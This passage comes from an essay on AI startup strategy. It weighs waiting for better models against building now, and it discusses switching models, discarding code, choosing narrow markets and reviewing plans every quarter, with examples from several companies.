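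A growing horizon changes which jobs a model can do at all. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job must wait until the horizon reaches its length L, which takes T · log₂(L/h) months from a present horizon of h. Starting from 27 hours, a job that takes one person six months, or about 1,000 hours, would come within reach in about 19 months. The person would have finished it long before. Under this reading, waiting pays only for jobs that would take one person more than about 26 months, and even then the model would succeed only half the time. (The match with the astronomers' 26 months is a coincidence.)

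Waiting makes most sense when the choice of technology is final. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) studies travellers to Barnard's Star who might leave early and be overtaken by faster ships. Mollick applied the idea to AI in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing, January 2024). He had helped design a board game that led teams through generating ideas, but GPT-4 then turned out to be better at generating ideas than most people, and he wrote that he could have waited.

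A reader replied that travellers can't change engines on the way, but a software project can switch to each new model. This changes the answer completely. If the project always uses the latest speed, the work done by month t is t_c · (2^(t/T) − 1), so the job takes

t = t_c · ln(1 + N / t_c)

If a job can switch to each new model without losing any work, starting now is always faster than waiting. With speed doubling every 3.6 months, a job that would take 12 months at today's speed takes 6.2 months if it starts now and keeps switching. If it waits for the best time to start and then stays with one model, it takes 9.5 months, including the wait. In practice, switching falls somewhere between losing nothing and starting again, depending on how much of the work a new model makes useless.

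Gottbrath and colleagues also counted only the date the job finishes, but a business earns money and learns before then. Suppose a product takes three months to build, and a core model will absorb it 18 months from now whenever it launches. Starting now leaves 15 months of sales, while waiting four months leaves 11, a loss of more than a quarter. The founder would also lose four months of learning what customers want. Mollick says he could never have built the AI version of his game without his years of designing games himself.

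### What people recommend, and how it has turned out

The most common advice is to build a product that improves when the model does. *A Blue Ocean Turns Red in <18 Months* distinguishes a better product from a simpler one. If a new model only lets the company delete prompts and error handling, customers gain nothing and competitors can copy the product more easily. Results are mixed. Harvey and OpenEvidence have grown with each model, while Jasper lost more than half its revenue. The strategy also depends on continued progress. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledge to slow down alarmed some of their start-up customers.

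Blank also recommends throwing code away often. He tells founders to ask what they would build if they were starting the company today. He would keep customer relationships, knowledge of the field, proprietary data, regulatory approvals and physical integrations, such as the work Chris's team had done to fit its software to an existing aircraft. He regards a large engineering team and per-user pricing as liabilities.

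Rebuilding now takes less work. Ethier (2026) reports in *The Man Who Disrupted Entrepreneurship Education Says AI Just Disrupted Him* that every team in Blank's 2026 Stanford class arrived on the first day with a finished product, which had never happened in 16 years. But Blank gives no figures on whether companies that discard their code do better. Anthropic's engineers have removed parts of their scaffolds as models improved, though they had the advantage of working for the company that trains the models. Ryze changed its product quickly, but Bodnar told her story only weeks afterwards, too early to know if the change had worked.

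Breunig advises start-ups to choose a narrow market or win a large share of a broad one within 12 months. Fortune (2026) recommends becoming part of customers' daily operations, because platform owners have mostly copied small, single-purpose features. Olson quotes the investor Nat Friedman, who points out that people who want an office cleaned hire a janitor service, not a generic labour service.

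Harvey's growth fits this advice, but Reforged Labs closed despite also having a narrow market and well-known customers. One possible reason is that game studios employ programmers who could build a replacement, while few law firms do. NeuroPixel.AI closed in April 2026 after five years, and the newsletter Failory listed it under "Eaten by Giants". These individual cases don't show how often a narrow market protects a company.

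Firms that can't predict the next model can still plan over shorter periods. In a December 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Mollick proposed judging how seriously a company takes AI by whether someone tries each new model on the company's own benchmarks and whether any plans change as a result. At METR's latest rate, a firm that reviews its plans every three months has to adjust to a 1.8-fold increase in the time horizon each time, rather than the tenfold increase it would face with yearly reviews.

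Uber provides some evidence for this approach, since it changed its methods partway through the year and lowered its cost per token. But it hasn't shown that the extra AI use was worth the money. A firm that revises its plans every quarter also spends more time planning.
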